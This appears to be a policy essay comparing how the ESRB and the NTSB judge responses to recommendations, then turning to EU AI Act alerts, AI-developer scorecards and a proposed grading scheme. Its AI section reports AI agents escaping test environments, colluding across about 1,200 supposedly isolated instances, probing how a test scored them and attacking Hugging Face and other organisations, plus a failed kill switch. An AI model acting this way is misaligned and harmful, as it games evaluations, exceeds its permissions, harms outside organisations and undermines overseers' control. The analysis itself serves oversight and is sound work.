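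If voting on a recommendation made authorities more likely to comply with it, those without a vote should do worse. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway are addressees but have no vote on the General Board. In the July 2024, August 2024 and January 2026 reports, they got nine overall grades between them. Seven were FC, and the other two went to Liechtenstein, an LC for the countercyclical buffer and an SE for bank branches. Nine grades are too few to settle the question, and officials from these countries work closely with colleagues who do vote. But a vote is clearly not necessary for a high grade. A better test would compare the grades of authorities that voted for a recommendation with the grades of those that voted against it, which would require the ESRB to release the votes.

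Assessors might also favour their own countries. The seven assessors of the countercyclical buffer came from central banks in Greece, Poland, Italy, Germany, France, Croatia and Hungary. The three addressees with an overall LC were Liechtenstein, Slovenia and Sweden, none of which had an assessor on the team. Three addressees drawn at random from the 31 would all come from outside the assessors' countries about 45% of the time, so this doesn't show favouritism. The team also gave France a PC for the information it published with its buffer rate, and Germany and Greece an LC for the variables they monitored.

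The remedial dialogue raised every grade it covered in January 2026, but it probably does not always do so, since ten grades of PC or lower remained in the final tables of July 2024. The provisional grades would show how much the dialogue raises the average, but not whether the upgrades were justified. To check this, a second team could grade a sample of the responses with all the added information but without seeing the first team's grades. The upgrades were probably justified if the second team's grades were close to the published ones, and probably too generous if its grades were clearly lower.

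## How accident investigators record a justified refusal

Like the ESRB, accident investigators make recommendations they cannot enforce, and they have done so for longer. They work out why an aircraft crashed or a train derailed, then recommend changes to regulators and companies. The US federal agency that does this, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), has issued more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967, according to its *Safety Recommendations*.

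Most of its aviation recommendations go to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation. The FAA describes a duty much like act or explain, in which the recipient does not have to carry out a recommendation but must reply formally and specify what it is or is not doing, and why.

Unlike the ESRB, the NTSB also sends recommendations to manufacturers, airlines and unions. It is more independent of the regulators it advises, because Congress took it out of the Department of Transportation in 1974. But like the ESRB's drafters, it has a stake in the responses it judges, because it wrote the recommendations.

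### How a recommendation gets its class

The NTSB gives every recommendation a status and keeps it open until the agency decides that the addressee has done enough or that more argument is pointless. A new recommendation starts as "Open—Await Response", according to the NTSB's *Status Explanation*. In a letter about an urgent recommendation, the NTSB (2024) asked for a reply within 90 days.

When a reply arrives, the class changes to "Open—Response Received" while staff evaluate the reply. According to NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the staff draft a letter that assigns a new class, and the Board members approve it. The President nominates members to the Board's five seats, and the Senate confirms them.

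The NTSB classes a response as "Open—Acceptable Response" if the addressee plans to do what it was asked, and as "Open—Acceptable Alternate Response" if the addressee plans something else that would meet the objective. If the addressee disagrees or moves too slowly, the class is "Open—Unacceptable Response", and the NTSB can ask it to reconsider. The NTSB can therefore hold an addressee to a promise for years, whereas an ESRB team grades what an addressee has done by a reporting date.

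The NTSB can also downgrade a response while the recommendation is still open. In its report on the 2009 Colgan Air crash, it reclassified two earlier recommendations as "Open—Unacceptable Response", and it closed several others as unacceptable and replaced them with new ones.

Roggow (2025), in *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations Through Content and Sentiment*, examined the 187 aviation recommendations that the NTSB issued from 2015 to 2019. By the end of January 2025 it had closed 118 of them, in these classes:

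| Class at closure | When the NTSB uses it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds Recommended Action | The addressee did more than the NTSB had in mind | 1 |
| Acceptable Action | The addressee did what the NTSB recommended | 68 |
| Acceptable Alternate Action | The addressee met the objective in another way | 11 |
| Reconsidered | The addressee rejected the recommendation and the NTSB agreed with its reasons | 4 |
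| No Longer Applicable | Events overtook the recommendation, for example because the company closed | 5 |
| Unacceptable Action | The addressee disagreed and the NTSB saw no point in arguing further, or it took too long | 29 |

The last row includes three recommendations that the NTSB replaced with new ones. The NTSB also has a separate class for addressees that never reply, so a reader can distinguish them from addressees whose arguments it rejected. The ESRB's grades do not always show this difference.

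### Another solution or a withdrawn recommendation

The NTSB records "Acceptable Alternate Action" when an addressee accepted that there was a problem and solved it in its own way. It records "Reconsidered" when an addressee rejected the recommendation and convinced the NTSB that it was right to do so, for example by showing that the proposed change would not work or would cause other problems. The first response reduces the risk, while the second may leave it unchanged, but the ESRB can record both as "sufficiently explained" (SE).

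"Reconsidered" is still a broad class. The NTSB also uses it when the addressee was already doing what the NTSB recommended, or when the recommendation went to the wrong organisation. Roggow found that the four reconsidered recommendations in his sample typically went to addressees that had dealt with the risk in the weeks before the NTSB formally issued them. In those cases the recommendation was late rather than wrong. Readers have to check the correspondence, which the NTSB publishes in its database, to find out why a recommendation was reconsidered.

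In 2012, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates accidents at chemical plants, used a single class, "Reconsidered/Superseded", for justified refusals, problems that the addressee had already fixed, and recommendations that the CSB had replaced with better ones. The number of cases in that class therefore didn't show how often an addressee had changed the investigators' minds.

How often investigators need an alternate class also depends on how they word their recommendations. Delegates to a 2008 meeting of ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, received a working paper advising that recommendations focus more on the safety problem and less on the suggested solution. If a recommendation only describes the problem, any effective solution satisfies it. But the addressee then has more room to claim that a weak measure is enough, and the investigator has less to check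 that measure against.

### A recommendation from issue to closure

NTSB recommendation A-19-29, issued in 2019, shows how an argument about an alternative can end. US rules exempt certain aerial work, such as aerial photography, from requirements that otherwise apply to commercial operators. The NTSB worried that operators would use the exemption for flights that were not really work, presumably including sightseeing trips where passengers take photographs. It asked the FAA to define "aerial work" and "aerial photography" in its regulations to cover only business-like operations.

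The FAA answered that it had already dealt with this by revising its internal guidance in 2019. It preferred to interpret "aerial work" flexibly so that it could decide which activities qualified, and it claimed that its data showed this was effective. The NTSB replied that guidance was not an acceptable alternative to a definition in the regulations. The FAA repeated its position and said it would take no further action. In 2025 the Board voted to close the recommendation as "Unacceptable Action", although it still believed that operators might exploit the exemption.

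In its published summary, the NTSB does not respond to the FAA's claim about its data. Finland could make a similar complaint about the ESRB's answer on the Norwegian buffer, but in the NTSB's case readers at least have both sides' reasons. Title 49 of the US Code requires the NTSB to send Congress a yearly list of the recommendations to the Department of Transportation and the Coast Guard that it closed as unacceptable, with any explanation from either side.

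The list for 2025 has seven entries, six for the FAA and one for the Coast Guard. Two of them help to show where the NTSB draws the line:

- **A-21-49:** The NTSB asked the FAA to tell its inspectors about an accident and remind them of the guidance on airlines going through major changes, such as mergers. The FAA pointed to a message it had sent to all its employees before the NTSB issued the recommendation. An addressee that has already complied can get "Reconsidered", but the message covered only the accident and did not emphasise the guidance, so the NTSB closed the recommendation as unacceptable.
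- **M-12-9:** The NTSB asked the Coast Guard to bring its testing of civilian staff after accidents into line with federal rules. The Coast Guard introduced drug tests but not alcohol tests, and the NTSB closed this as unacceptable too.

An ESRB team would probably have graded the Coast Guard partially compliant (PC), since it did part of what the NTSB wanted. The NTSB has no class for partial compliance. Its classes distinguish more kinds of refusal than the ESRB's grades do, but fewer degrees of action.

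### How often addressees persuade the NTSB

The NTSB reports that addressees have implemented 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed since 1967. Its annual report for 2025 counts 113 closures as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, or 90% acceptable. The NTSB leaves closures marked "Reconsidered" or "No Longer Applicable" out of both groups. Its web page, updated in August 2026, uses the same counting rule but lists only 67 acceptable and nine unacceptable closures for 2025, or 88% acceptable. Neither source explains the difference.

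Rates based on closed recommendations leave out disputes that are still going on. In 2025 the NTSB closed five recommendations to the Federal Railroad Administration, all as acceptable, but 38 others were open with an unacceptable response at the end of the year. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) cites a journalism centre's count, in which the railway regulator had acted on five of 81 recommendations. The FAA had nine recommendations closed as acceptable, six closed as unacceptable and 60 open with an unacceptable response.

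In Roggow's sample, the NTSB accepted four out of 33 refusals, or 12%, if "Reconsidered" counts as an accepted refusal and "Unacceptable Action" as a rejected one. If the 11 alternate actions also count as accepted, the rate is 15 out of 44, or 34%. The ESRB's acceptance rate is 100%, though the comparison is rough.

The NTSB's rate understates how often it accepts refusals, because "Unacceptable Action" also includes addressees that did part of the work or took too long. The ESRB's rate is inflated by authorities that never had an occasion to act, but it is also 100% for the 16 countries that chose not to reciprocate in 2024, so differences in counting explain only part of the gap between the two rates.

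The NTSB's independence probably explains some of the rest, since its members do not need to stay on good terms with the FAA. The NTSB also often asks for new regulations, which a regulator may resist more than a request for a report. An agency that judges objections to its own ideas may also be stubborn, in which case some of the 29 addressees were right, though we can't tell how many from the rates alone.

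### The European rule for aviation

The European Union gave its accident investigators a simpler procedure with firm deadlines. Regulation (EU) No 996/2010 covers civil aviation accidents, and Article 2 defines a safety recommendation as a "proposal", in the text that aviationreporting.eu reproduces. Article 18 sets out what happens next:

1. The addressee has 90 days from receiving the letter to tell the investigators what it has done or is considering and, where appropriate, how long it will need. If it is doing nothing, it must give its reasons.
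2. The investigators have 60 days from receiving the reply to tell the addressee whether they consider it adequate. If they disagree with a decision to take no action, they must justify their view.

The 90-day deadline applies only to the reply, so an addressee can meet it with a plan that takes years to carry out. The investigators have to give reasons only when they reject a refusal. When they accept one, they may therefore record only that the reply was adequate, and the public would not learn whether the addressee had found another solution or had shown the investigators to be wrong. In this respect the rule is no more informative than the SE grade.

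The accident investigators' system has the advantage of setting deadlines for both the addressee and the investigators. The ESRB's founding regulation gives its assessors no deadline for answering an addressee. Addressees can also publish the investigators' assessments of their replies. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, receives recommendations from investigators in many countries, and its review for 2023 includes a chart of how they have assessed its replies since 2019.

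### What SE would look like in finer classes

Some of the explanations that the ESRB graded SE would fall into different NTSB classes, and one kind would not fit any of them.

| Explanation that the ESRB accepted | Nearest NTSB class |
|---|---|
| Slovakia could already exchange information on bank branches without a special agreement | Reconsidered, because the addressee met the aim beforehand |
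| A few countries relied on their own capital buffer instead of reciprocating Estonia's | Acceptable Alternate Action |
| The European Banking Authority thought its guidelines would duplicate existing rules | Reconsidered, or No Longer Applicable if newer law had removed the need |
| Sixteen countries' banks had too little business abroad for reciprocity to matter | Reconsidered, because the measure would have achieved little there |
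| Nobody had asked an authority for information | None |

The finer classes would help readers assess the recommendations as well as the addressees. Many alternate actions would suggest that the ESRB had identified a real risk but specified the remedy too narrowly. Many reconsidered requests would suggest that it had misjudged the risk or asked the wrong authorities. The SE grade does not distinguish between these patterns.

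The last row shows a weakness of the NTSB's scheme, which has no class for a duty that has not yet come up. The NTSB doesn't need one because its recommendations mostly ask for a one-off change, such as a new rule or a revised manual. Most of the SE grades in the January 2026 report on bank branches were for duties that had not yet come up.

Classifying responses also takes time and argument. In Roggow's sample, the closed recommendations took an average of 1,381 days to close, or almost four years, and the 187 recommendations generated an average of 7.3 letters each. The average closing time will rise once the NTSB closes the other 69. Much of this time goes into writing regulations, which would be slow under any grading system. The ESRB was no quicker with its recommendation on bank branches, which took more than six years from issue to final grades.

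Urgent recommendations make it easier to distinguish the time taken to act from the time taken to process the response. In 2018 the NTSB asked the FAA to ban certain passenger flights with open doors unless passengers could get out of their harnesses quickly. According to Roggow, the FAA imposed the ban three days later, but the NTSB did not close the recommendation until day 129. Replies about less urgent recommendations can take longer. In August 2023 the FAA wrote to the NTSB about five recommendations that followed the crash of an air tour helicopter in Hawaii. The NTSB (2024) replied the following July, more than ten months later, whereas European investigators would have had 60 days to reply.

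A slow procedure is hardest on an addressee with a good reason to refuse, because the recommendation stays open until the NTSB accepts that reason. In December 2007 the NTSB issued several recommendations on lithium batteries, which the US hazardous materials regulator tracked on its *Closed Recommendations* page. The NTSB closed one as "Acceptable Action" in July 2010 and two others as "Reconsidered" in December 2012, five years after issuing them.

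## Existing AI alerts and scorecards

The European Union already has a scientific panel, working under its AI Act, that can send formal alerts about AI models. The alerts go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Unlike the ESRB and the NTSB, the panel does not judge the replies it gets. Private groups have also graded AI developers, mostly on what the companies publish.

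### The scientific panel and its alerts

The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). It lists 60 members, most of them academics, who serve as individuals for two-year terms. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for an AI developer or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. The panel is therefore more independent of the companies than an ESRB assessment team is of the authorities it grades. But it depends heavily on the Commission, which chooses the members, appoints the chair from among them and provides the secretariat.

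The panel's formal warning is called a "qualified alert". According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, an online copy of that AI Act provision, the panel can send one if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. In the Act, "systemic risk" concerns risks from AI models, not banks. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the law presumes a model has the necessary "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation. Developers of models with systemic risk have extra duties, including assessing risks, maintaining cybersecurity and reporting serious incidents.

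An alert must contain at least a contact point at the developer, a description of the facts and the panel's reasons, and any other information the panel considers relevant. The panel does not have to propose a remedy, so an alert may contain nothing like the ESRB's compliance criteria. This lets the panel warn about a danger before it knows how to fix it, but makes it harder to tell later whether anyone responded well.

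An alert needs the votes of a simple majority of all members, or at least 31 of the 60. Missing the vote therefore has the same effect as voting against the alert, unless the panel's rules of procedure let members agree by staying silent. The Commission justified the majority rule by citing the possible consequences for the developer. Only a third of the members, or 20, are needed for the panel to ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer.

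Members can start work on an alert whenever they like, but the regulation provides pay only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so experts who prepare an alert on their own initiative would apparently do so unpaid. This is an awkward incentive, because the most valuable alert is likely to concern a risk the Office has not noticed.

### What the AI Office must do in reply

Once an alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, which let the Commission demand information from a developer, evaluate the model itself and request corrective measures. If it decides against all of these, the regulation requires it to "close the qualified alert". The Office can ask for more information at any time before it decides. The deadline is much shorter than the year or so that the ESRB takes to publish grades.

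The regulation does not require the AI Office to give anyone its reasons for closing an alert, though the Office must give reasons when it turns down two less serious kinds of request.

| Request to the AI Office | Who makes it | Duty if the Office says no |
|---|---|---|
| Expert help with enforcing the AI Act | A national market surveillance authority | Notify the authority and give reasons |
| A demand for information from a developer | The panel's rapporteur, with the support of a third of the members | Notify the panel and give reasons |
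| A qualified alert | A majority of the panel | Close the alert |

The Office must also report regularly to the AI Board, which represents the Member States, on the panel's requests for information and what the Office decided. For alerts, it must inform the Board only of the measures it takes. The Board might therefore never hear about an alert that the Office closed without taking measures.

The drafters required reasons in two neighbouring articles, so it is hard to argue that they also meant to require them for closing an alert. The EU treaties do require legal acts to state their reasons, but closing an alert may not count as such an act. The regulation provides for a secure online interface with a function for closing alerts, so the panel would presumably find out that its alert had been closed, but it might not find out why.

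The Office may sometimes have a good reason not to explain itself publicly, since an explanation could reveal trade secrets or warn a developer about a coming inspection. But these reasons don't apply to the panel, whose members have all signed declarations of confidentiality. In a short confidential note, the Office could tell them whether it thought they were wrong about the risk, was already dealing with the matter, or believed it lacked the legal power to act.

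A developer does not have to answer an alert either. It must respond only once the Commission sends it a request for information, but that duty is much stronger than any the ESRB can impose. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a developer that ignores such a request, or gives an incomplete or misleading answer, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The EU therefore has strong powers over developers, but its own office has almost no duty to explain why it did not use them.

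The regulation also leaves unclear whether the public would learn of an alert. It requires the secretariat to publish the "opinions or recommendations" that the panel gives in carrying out its tasks, unless this would disclose confidential information. Issuing alerts is one of those tasks, but the publication requirement does not mention alerts.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The other covered safety, security, outside evaluation of models and monitoring after release.

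The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, told European news agencies that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, as Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their models had attacked other organisations during tests. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

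The panel held a special meeting about these incidents on 9 October. It then contributed questions for the Office's further requests to the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November. The Office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of its test environment, about any effect on the EU, and about what the companies had changed as a result. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon these requests went out on Friday, 6 November. By then the companies had answered the earlier requests, and the Office was still analysing their replies.

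The sources disagree about when the Office first asked about the incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that requests sent before mid-October were already about the incidents, because the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. In her firsthand account in Lisbon, Virkkunen described the earlier requests as general ones about outside testing and monitoring, and said the specific questions about incidents came in November.

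The panel has probably not issued a qualified alert, but it could have sent one in confidence. None of the European Commission's accounts of the panel's work up to 25 November mentions one. The Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) doesn't either, although the panel's chair spoke to the Board that day and the members discussed recent incidents.

The experts also had little need to issue an alert. Alerts are most useful when the experts know something that the Office does not, and these incidents had been widely reported. Contributing questions was also quicker than gathering 31 votes. But this informal route leaves no separate record of what the experts asked for and what the Office left out.

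Developers may also dispute whether the AI Act applies to a model they have not released. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission will not enforce the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. No court has ruled on this, so one of the first serious explanations the AI Office has to judge may be a developer's claim that the Act does not cover its model.

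The Office can also get information from sources other than the developers. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for insiders, such as engineers and contractors, and a complaints procedure for companies that build products on someone else's model. The public also has a complaints tool, but it does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers.

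### How outsiders score AI developers

Outsiders graded companies in three assessments in 2025, before the incidents of summer 2026. They had no power to make the companies answer.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on the commitments they made to the US government from 2023 onwards. It grades their publicly disclosed behaviour against a detailed rubric based on eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half.

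The lowest scores were for protecting model weights, the learned numbers someone would have to steal to copy a model. The average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero, so the other five averaged about 54%. The researchers counted only public evidence, so a zero could mean that a company protected its weights badly or that it protected them well and published nothing about it. Companies also have better reason to say little about security than about the other subjects. The score is therefore a poor measure of how safe the weights are, though it fairly reflects what the public can verify.

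The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes an *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts gave eight companies letter grades in six areas, including risk assessment and existential safety, which covers plans for controlling future systems that might threaten humanity. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including Meta and xAI, got grades in the D range. No company got better than a D for existential safety.

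The institute gave its experts public information and also sent the companies a questionnaire, so a company could add evidence before the grading, somewhat as an addressee does by filling in the ESRB's template. A company that didn't respond gave the experts less to credit, and because one of the six areas was information sharing, secrecy could lower its grade twice. The experts had more room for judgement than a checklist would allow and could have given credit for a good argument, but readers can't easily tell from a letter grade whether they did.

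In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues graded 12 safety frameworks, which are companies' written plans for managing catastrophic risks from their models. They graded the documents, not the companies' conduct, against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. They calculated that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 52%.

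These low scores partly reflect a demanding rubric, since even the best parts of every framework combined would earn only about half marks. The ESRB has the opposite problem, with averages close to full marks. Neither kind of average is much use without the grading criteria.

| Grading | Evidence | Results | Effect of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 16 companies | Public disclosures | Average a little over half, highest 83% | No credit |
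| AI Safety Index, 8 companies | Public information and a questionnaire | C+ to the D range | Less evidence to credit, and a lower grade for sharing information |
| Safety frameworks, 12 companies | The published framework | 8% to 35% | No credit for practices left out of the document |

None of the three has a grade like the ESRB's "sufficiently explained" (SE). If a company wrote that it had decided against a numerical limit on acceptable risk because nobody can yet estimate such numbers reliably, an ESRB team could accept that explanation and give full marks. The researchers who graded the frameworks looked for the limit itself, so the company would presumably score little better on that point than one that had never considered the question.

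Because the grading is this strict, companies can't argue their way to a high score, and two researchers should get similar results from the same documents. But a developer with a good reason to do something differently has no incentive to publish that reason. The gradings also reward writing things down, which is easier for companies with large policy teams. A small company that is careful but publishes little may score below a careless one that publishes a lot.

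### The Hugging Face incident and the limits of self-reporting

A company's account of itself can also be incomplete because the company doesn't know what happened. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had probably done it during testing. If asked on 15 July whether its models had attacked another company, OpenAI could have honestly answered no. The dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and from coverage in Fortune.

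OpenAI published that report on 26 August. METR and Redwood, two outside organisations that study AI safety, published their own reports the same day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

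METR also helped to correct the public account of why it happened. Earlier in August, Help Net Security had written that the model was looking for test answers. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them. A company that only locked away the answers would therefore leave the main cause in place.

Hugging Face could see the damage to its own systems but not the test that had caused it. OpenAI had its agents' records and knew how it had set up the test, but it also had the most to lose from an unflattering account. METR, which had no such stake, studied the agents' messages and reasoning. Those records would have had to come from OpenAI, so an outside investigator like METR can check a company's interpretation more easily than it can check whether the company handed over everything.

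The scientific panel on AI that the United Nations set up in 2025 examined the incident from a greater distance. In September its 40 experts published a brief, summarised in the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that considered the incident alongside wider research. They found that the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity, but they were more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. They did not predict a severe loss of control. A panel like this can judge what an incident means for other developers, but is poorly placed to discover facts that the company has missed. It also overlaps with the EU's panel, because Yoshua Bengio, one of its two chairs, sits on both.

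Investigating one incident also reveals little about how many others there were. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that OpenAI and Anthropic had sent the AI Office incident reports, as the AI Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing. Anthropic, for example, reported at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during tests that went back to April, and Reuters (2026) reported in September that the company had disclosed a fourth case.

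Hugging Face supplied a second account of the same event, as the receiving authorities did in the ESRB's check on bank branches, but nobody had arranged for it to do so. If the agents had broken into a company that didn't notice, or that preferred to keep quiet, there would have been no second account.

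## A way to grade responses to an AI alert

The procedure below is a proposal that adapts the ESRB's method to an AI alert body. Its rules and numbers are new except where a source is named. It assumes that the body attaches specific requests to each alert, and that it can publish its judgements but cannot compel anyone to act.

An AI developer has already responded to outside experts in a way close to "act or explain". In 2025 OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. It trained the model to do harmful tasks to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine and gave METR its reasons for not adopting the other eight.

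Suppose an ESRB team had graded this response with equal weights and given full marks for the nine. OpenAI would have scored 1.00, or fully compliant (FC), if the team had accepted all eight explanations, and 9 ÷ 17 = 0.53, or partially compliant (PC), if it had rejected them all. Three accepted explanations would have been enough for largely compliant (LC). The grade would therefore have depended mostly on how the team judged the explanations, which is the part of the ESRB's method with the fewest rules.

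### The authority and the developer

Experts can send an alert to an authority, which has to decide whether to use its powers, or to a developer, whom they ask to change something. These call for different kinds of response, so the body should grade them separately.

An authority may be right to do nothing about an alert, for example if the developer fixed the fault the next day. The alert body should therefore grade how the authority decided, by checking whether it answered on time, dealt with each finding and gave a reason that passes the test below. The body should not mark an authority down because a model is still risky if the authority had no power to intervene.

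The authority may also know more than the experts do. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists three ways authorities learn of serious risks under the EU's AI Act: external alerts, information that companies must submit, and the authorities' own investigations. An authority that rejects an alert because of confidential information from a company could at least tell the experts where the information came from and which of their findings it contradicts.

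A developer responds to an alert by changing its model or how it offers it, so the body should grade whether the risk fell. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a proposal for regulating advanced AI, argues that regulators must be able to assess whether each developer's way of complying is adequate, and correct it if necessary. An alert body could make that assessment, but it would need authority to correct a developer's approach.

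Averaging the two grades would be misleading. If a developer refuses every request and the authority opens an investigation within days, the average is a middling grade that describes neither. One grade can still affect the other. If an authority declines to act because the developer has promised to fix the problem, and the developer then breaks that promise, the body should look at the authority's explanation again.

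### Four claims and how to check them

Most explanations for ignoring an AI alert would probably make one of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence the body should ask for | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The risk does not apply | Tests of the version named in the alert, with its safeguards off, and the assumptions behind them | An outside evaluator with access to the model |
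| Another measure covers it | The date the measure started and the results of attempts to defeat it | An evaluator who tries to defeat it |
| The step is disproportionate | Its cost in money, computing and delay, and a cheaper step with the same purpose | The authority, which can demand records |
| The finding is wrong | The specific error, and enough repetitions of the experts' own test | Experts who did not work on the alert |

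A developer that claims the risk does not apply will usually point to a test in which the model failed to do the dangerous thing. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies assumptions behind such tests. The developer must have thought of all the important ways the harm could happen, the test task must resemble the real one, and the testers must have tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to state and justify these assumptions, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. They think developers cannot currently justify many of them.

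An alert body could not apply that standard in full, because hardly any explanation would pass and the body could not order a halt anyway. But its question is much narrower than whether a model is safe in general. It can ask the developer to write down the assumptions behind one test of one risk, then ask an evaluator which looks weakest.

If a developer's claim rests on one test, the alert body should spend most of its effort on that test. For example, METR reported that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, beat the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations, all but ProtocolQA. Whether OpenAI would put a model in its "High" capability category therefore seemed to depend especially on ProtocolQA.

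The ESRB could also check many claims of this kind against a threshold that the addressee had not chosen. Few such thresholds exist for AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists making models of these risks comprehensive as an unresolved problem, and includes the question of how to combine evidence from sources such as tests, usage data and incident reports. The AI alert body would have to write its own threshold into the alert and describe it as a judgement, which a developer could then dispute openly.

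The claim that another measure covers the risk is easier to test, because an evaluator can try to defeat the measure. The body should not accept a description of the measure as evidence. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reported that on 20 September 2026 an automated kill switch failed and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. If a developer had cited this switch as its reason for not restricting a model, its explanation would have been honest but wrong.

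Some measures also stop working once users have their own copy of the model. OpenAI warned in its documentation for gpt-oss that determined attackers could retrain the models to bypass their refusals, and that it could not add safeguards or revoke access after release. A developer of a downloadable model therefore cannot rely on refusals or filters that users can remove.

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for testing the claim that a step is disproportionate. It sets out a three-step framework for deciding whether a particular evaluation is worth its burden on the developer. The evaluation must be suitable, meaning that it would produce meaningful information, and it must be necessary. The burden includes computing, staff effort and disruption to a model's release, according to a summary by Irregular,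 a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the paper (*Science Policy Forum Paper*). The paper also had co-authors from the AI Office and the Commission's research centre (European Commission, *New paper in Science*, 2026), so developers have some reason to expect the Office to take a similar approach.

The framework covers requests for evaluations. It needs an addition for requests to restrict access, because their main cost is lost revenue. When grading an objection to such a request, the body could count revenue lost while an evaluation is under way, but not revenue lost because the developer delayed the evaluation. It should also expect the developer to propose a less costly step. For example, a developer that objects to closing a model to everyone could offer to close it to anonymous users. If the developer offers no alternative, it has shown only that it prefers not to act.

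If the developer claims that the experts' finding is wrong, the experts must first provide enough detail for someone to repeat their test. Language models do not behave the same way every time, so a few runs without the dangerous behaviour prove little. If the behaviour occurs in about 1% of runs, there is still a roughly 37% chance (0.99^100) that it will not appear in 100 runs, and about a 5% chance that it will not appear in 300. The body should state in the alert how many runs without the behaviour it would accept as a refutation.

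If assessors still doubt an explanation, an alert body could accept it until a stated date, by which the developer must supply the missing evidence. If the developer doesn't, the grade becomes "insufficiently explained" (IE). The ESRB's assessors, by contrast, must give an explanation either full marks or none.

### A hypothetical alert with three requests

Suppose an alert body finds signs that a new model can break into the control systems of water utilities with little human help. It sends the developer an alert with three requests. The developer replies as follows:

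| Request | Weight | Response | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let an outside evaluator run a named test | 0.5 | Declines, because the answers had leaked into the model's training data and the result would mean nothing. The body agrees | SE = 1 |
| Restrict access until an outside evaluation is done | 0.3 | Declines, because this would inconvenience customers. It gives no figures and offers no smaller step. The body rejects this | IE = 0 |
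| Report by the deadline | 0.2 | Reports on time | FC = 1 |

Under the ESRB's arithmetic, the developer scores:

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.70

This is largely compliant, although no outsider has evaluated the model and anyone can still use it. Without the report, the score would be 0.50, or partially compliant, so the developer gets a positive grade for sending a letter on time.

Three changes would fix this. First, the body should publish explained inaction separately from action. Here the developer acted on requests with 20% of the weight, had an accepted explanation for 50% and refused 30% without a good reason. The score is still 0.70, but a reader who sees all three figures won't think the developer did most of what the body asked.

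The next change is to mark some requests as critical and cap the overall grade at materially non-compliant (MN) if the developer gets IE or non-compliant (NC) on one of them. Barring only the positive grades would still allow a PC, which the ESRB defines as meeting the most important requirements, and this developer did not meet them. With access marked as critical, the developer's overall grade is MN. The body has to mark the critical requests in the alert itself, because otherwise it could wait for the reply and then mark as critical whatever the developer refused.

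The last change is to split the SE grade, as accident investigators do when they distinguish an alternate action from a recommendation they have reconsidered. In the example, the developer showed that the named test was useless, so the body should withdraw that request and drop it from the calculation. The other two weights, 0.3 and 0.2, become 0.6 and 0.4, and the score is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40. If the developer had instead asked a government institute to run a different, sound test, that alternate action would count as action and earn full marks for the request, so the score would stay at 0.70.

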